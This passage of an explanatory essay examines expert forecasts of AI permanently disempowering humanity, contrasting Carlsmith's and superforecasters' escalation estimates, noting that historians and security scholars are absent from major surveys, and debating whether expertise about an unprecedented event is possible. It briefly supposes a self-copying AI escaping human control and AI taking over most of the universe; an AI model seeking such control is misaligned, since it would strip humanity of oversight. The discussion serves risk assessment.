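### Institutions, conflict and power

Whether AI permanently disempowers humanity depends partly on what governments, armies and companies do when something goes wrong. Political scientists, historians and security scholars study this, and the figures suggest that much of the disagreement is about how these institutions would respond.

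Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his premises gave similar estimates of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster (14% and 10%), but very different estimates of the chance that such a disaster would escalate to permanent disempowerment (40% and 5%). Combining his 14% with their 5% gives a 0.7% chance of disempowerment, while combining their 10% with his 40% gives about 4%. The result therefore depends far more on whose estimate of the escalation one uses than on whose estimate of the initial disaster.

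That escalation depends partly on the technical question of what the AI systems can do, but also on how quickly states notice a threat and whether rivals cooperate against it. Soares and Carlsmith debated this using the examples of COVID-19 and the Three Mile Island accident, but neither is a historian or a scholar of disasters.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend breaking a prediction into its assumptions, because once it's clear which assumption people disagree about, it's also clearer whose expertise applies to it. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, later examined five well-known predictions this way, beginning with those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name.

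The strongest reason not to defer to scholars of power is that everything they know comes from human conflicts. Rebels need food and can be bribed or frightened, and a dictator eventually dies. An AI system that copies itself may have none of these weaknesses. Armstrong and Sotala warn that historians, physicists and chief executives, however distinguished in their own fields, are generally no better than anyone else when they talk about AI. The first ESPAI paper also cites a study in which political experts forecast less accurately than crude extrapolation.

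None of the main surveys reports what these disciplines think. ESPAI, the XPT, LEAP and the MIT Delphi study don't give separate figures for philosophers, economists, historians or political scientists on the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. A smaller poll of one of these professions may exist, but the well-known numbers don't include one. Several studies come close:

- **Philosophers.** Four of Carlsmith's reviewers were philosophers, too few to represent a profession. Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, written with a co-author and published in a philosophy journal, derives rough estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Those come from the structure of an argument and not from asking colleagues.
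- **Economists.** LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AI's effect on society and the date of AGI. The ninth covered catastrophe, but the published summary combines all the experts in one median.
- **Security scholars.** The XPT recruited specialists in nuclear war and biological threats, many of them from universities and think tanks, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Judging by the sizes of the groups, about 46 of the forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 came from experts on subjects other than AI.
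- **Social scientists.** University College London's survey reached some who study AI's effects, but the survey asked what worried them most and not how likely a catastrophe was.

Historians are missing even from this list. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing historians of technology into AI forecasting, along with econometricians and cognitive scientists, because forecasters draw on a narrow range of disciplines and may share blind spots. Their review is about when AGI will arrive, but the argument is stronger for disempowerment because more of that question lies outside computer science.

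Researchers could give a few hundred scholars of war, revolutions and disasters a short description of a serious AI incident and ask how often they would expect governments to regain control. The scholars could draw on what they know without needing an opinion about machine learning. Such a poll would be cheap compared with ESPAI.

### Expertise about something that has never happened

Some critics think the search for the right experts is hopeless. People usually become good at judging something by doing it many times and finding out quickly when they are wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody has ever seen humanity lose control of its future, and if it happened, nobody could use the experience to make better forecasts afterwards. Armstrong and Sotala thought that even predicting when AI would arrive, which is an easier problem, was a task "simply not suited for good expert performance".

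Conitzer describes a meeting organised by the nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, where he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable to let AI improve itself. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had different futures in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots by itself but still thinks in ways people can follow, or AI whose ideas are as far beyond us as choosing between moving to Japan or Turkey is beyond a dog. He isn't sure that anyone has thought hard about which of these to expect. If specialists don't yet agree on what they are picturing, it's hard to say what would make one person's probability estimate better than another's.

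An unprecedented event can still have parts that experts understand. In early 2020 nobody was an expert on COVID-19, but a virologist still knew more about it than a lawyer did. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier atomic explosions to study, but they understood the reactions well enough to calculate that it wouldn't.

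Expertise can also be measured relative to the public. The XPT's participants were far more accurate on the resolved questions than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This advantage is modest evidence of expertise, though it may not last over eighty years.

The critics can answer that both examples rely on something AI lacks. Virologists could help because the new virus resembled old ones, and the physicists had a theory they had already tested. No comparable theory predicts what goals an AI system will end up with. Field's experts also disagreed about whether advanced AI will resemble earlier tools or something more like a rival species, so people can't settle which past cases are relevant by appealing to experts on those cases.

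So the defence works better for parts of the problem than for the overall probability. An AI researcher can say whether a proposed safeguard would stop a particular system, and a historian can say how often states have given up a dangerous weapon. But combining such answers into a single probability requires judging how they depend on one another, and nobody has a record of doing that well for a comparable problem.

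The critics' argument weakens low estimates as much as high ones, though people sometimes use it to support low ones. If nobody is an expert, Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% has no more authority than Geoffrey Irving's 50%. Conitzer concludes that nobody can claim self-improving AI is safe while we understand it so poorly, but by the same reasoning, nobody can claim to know that it would probably be fatal.
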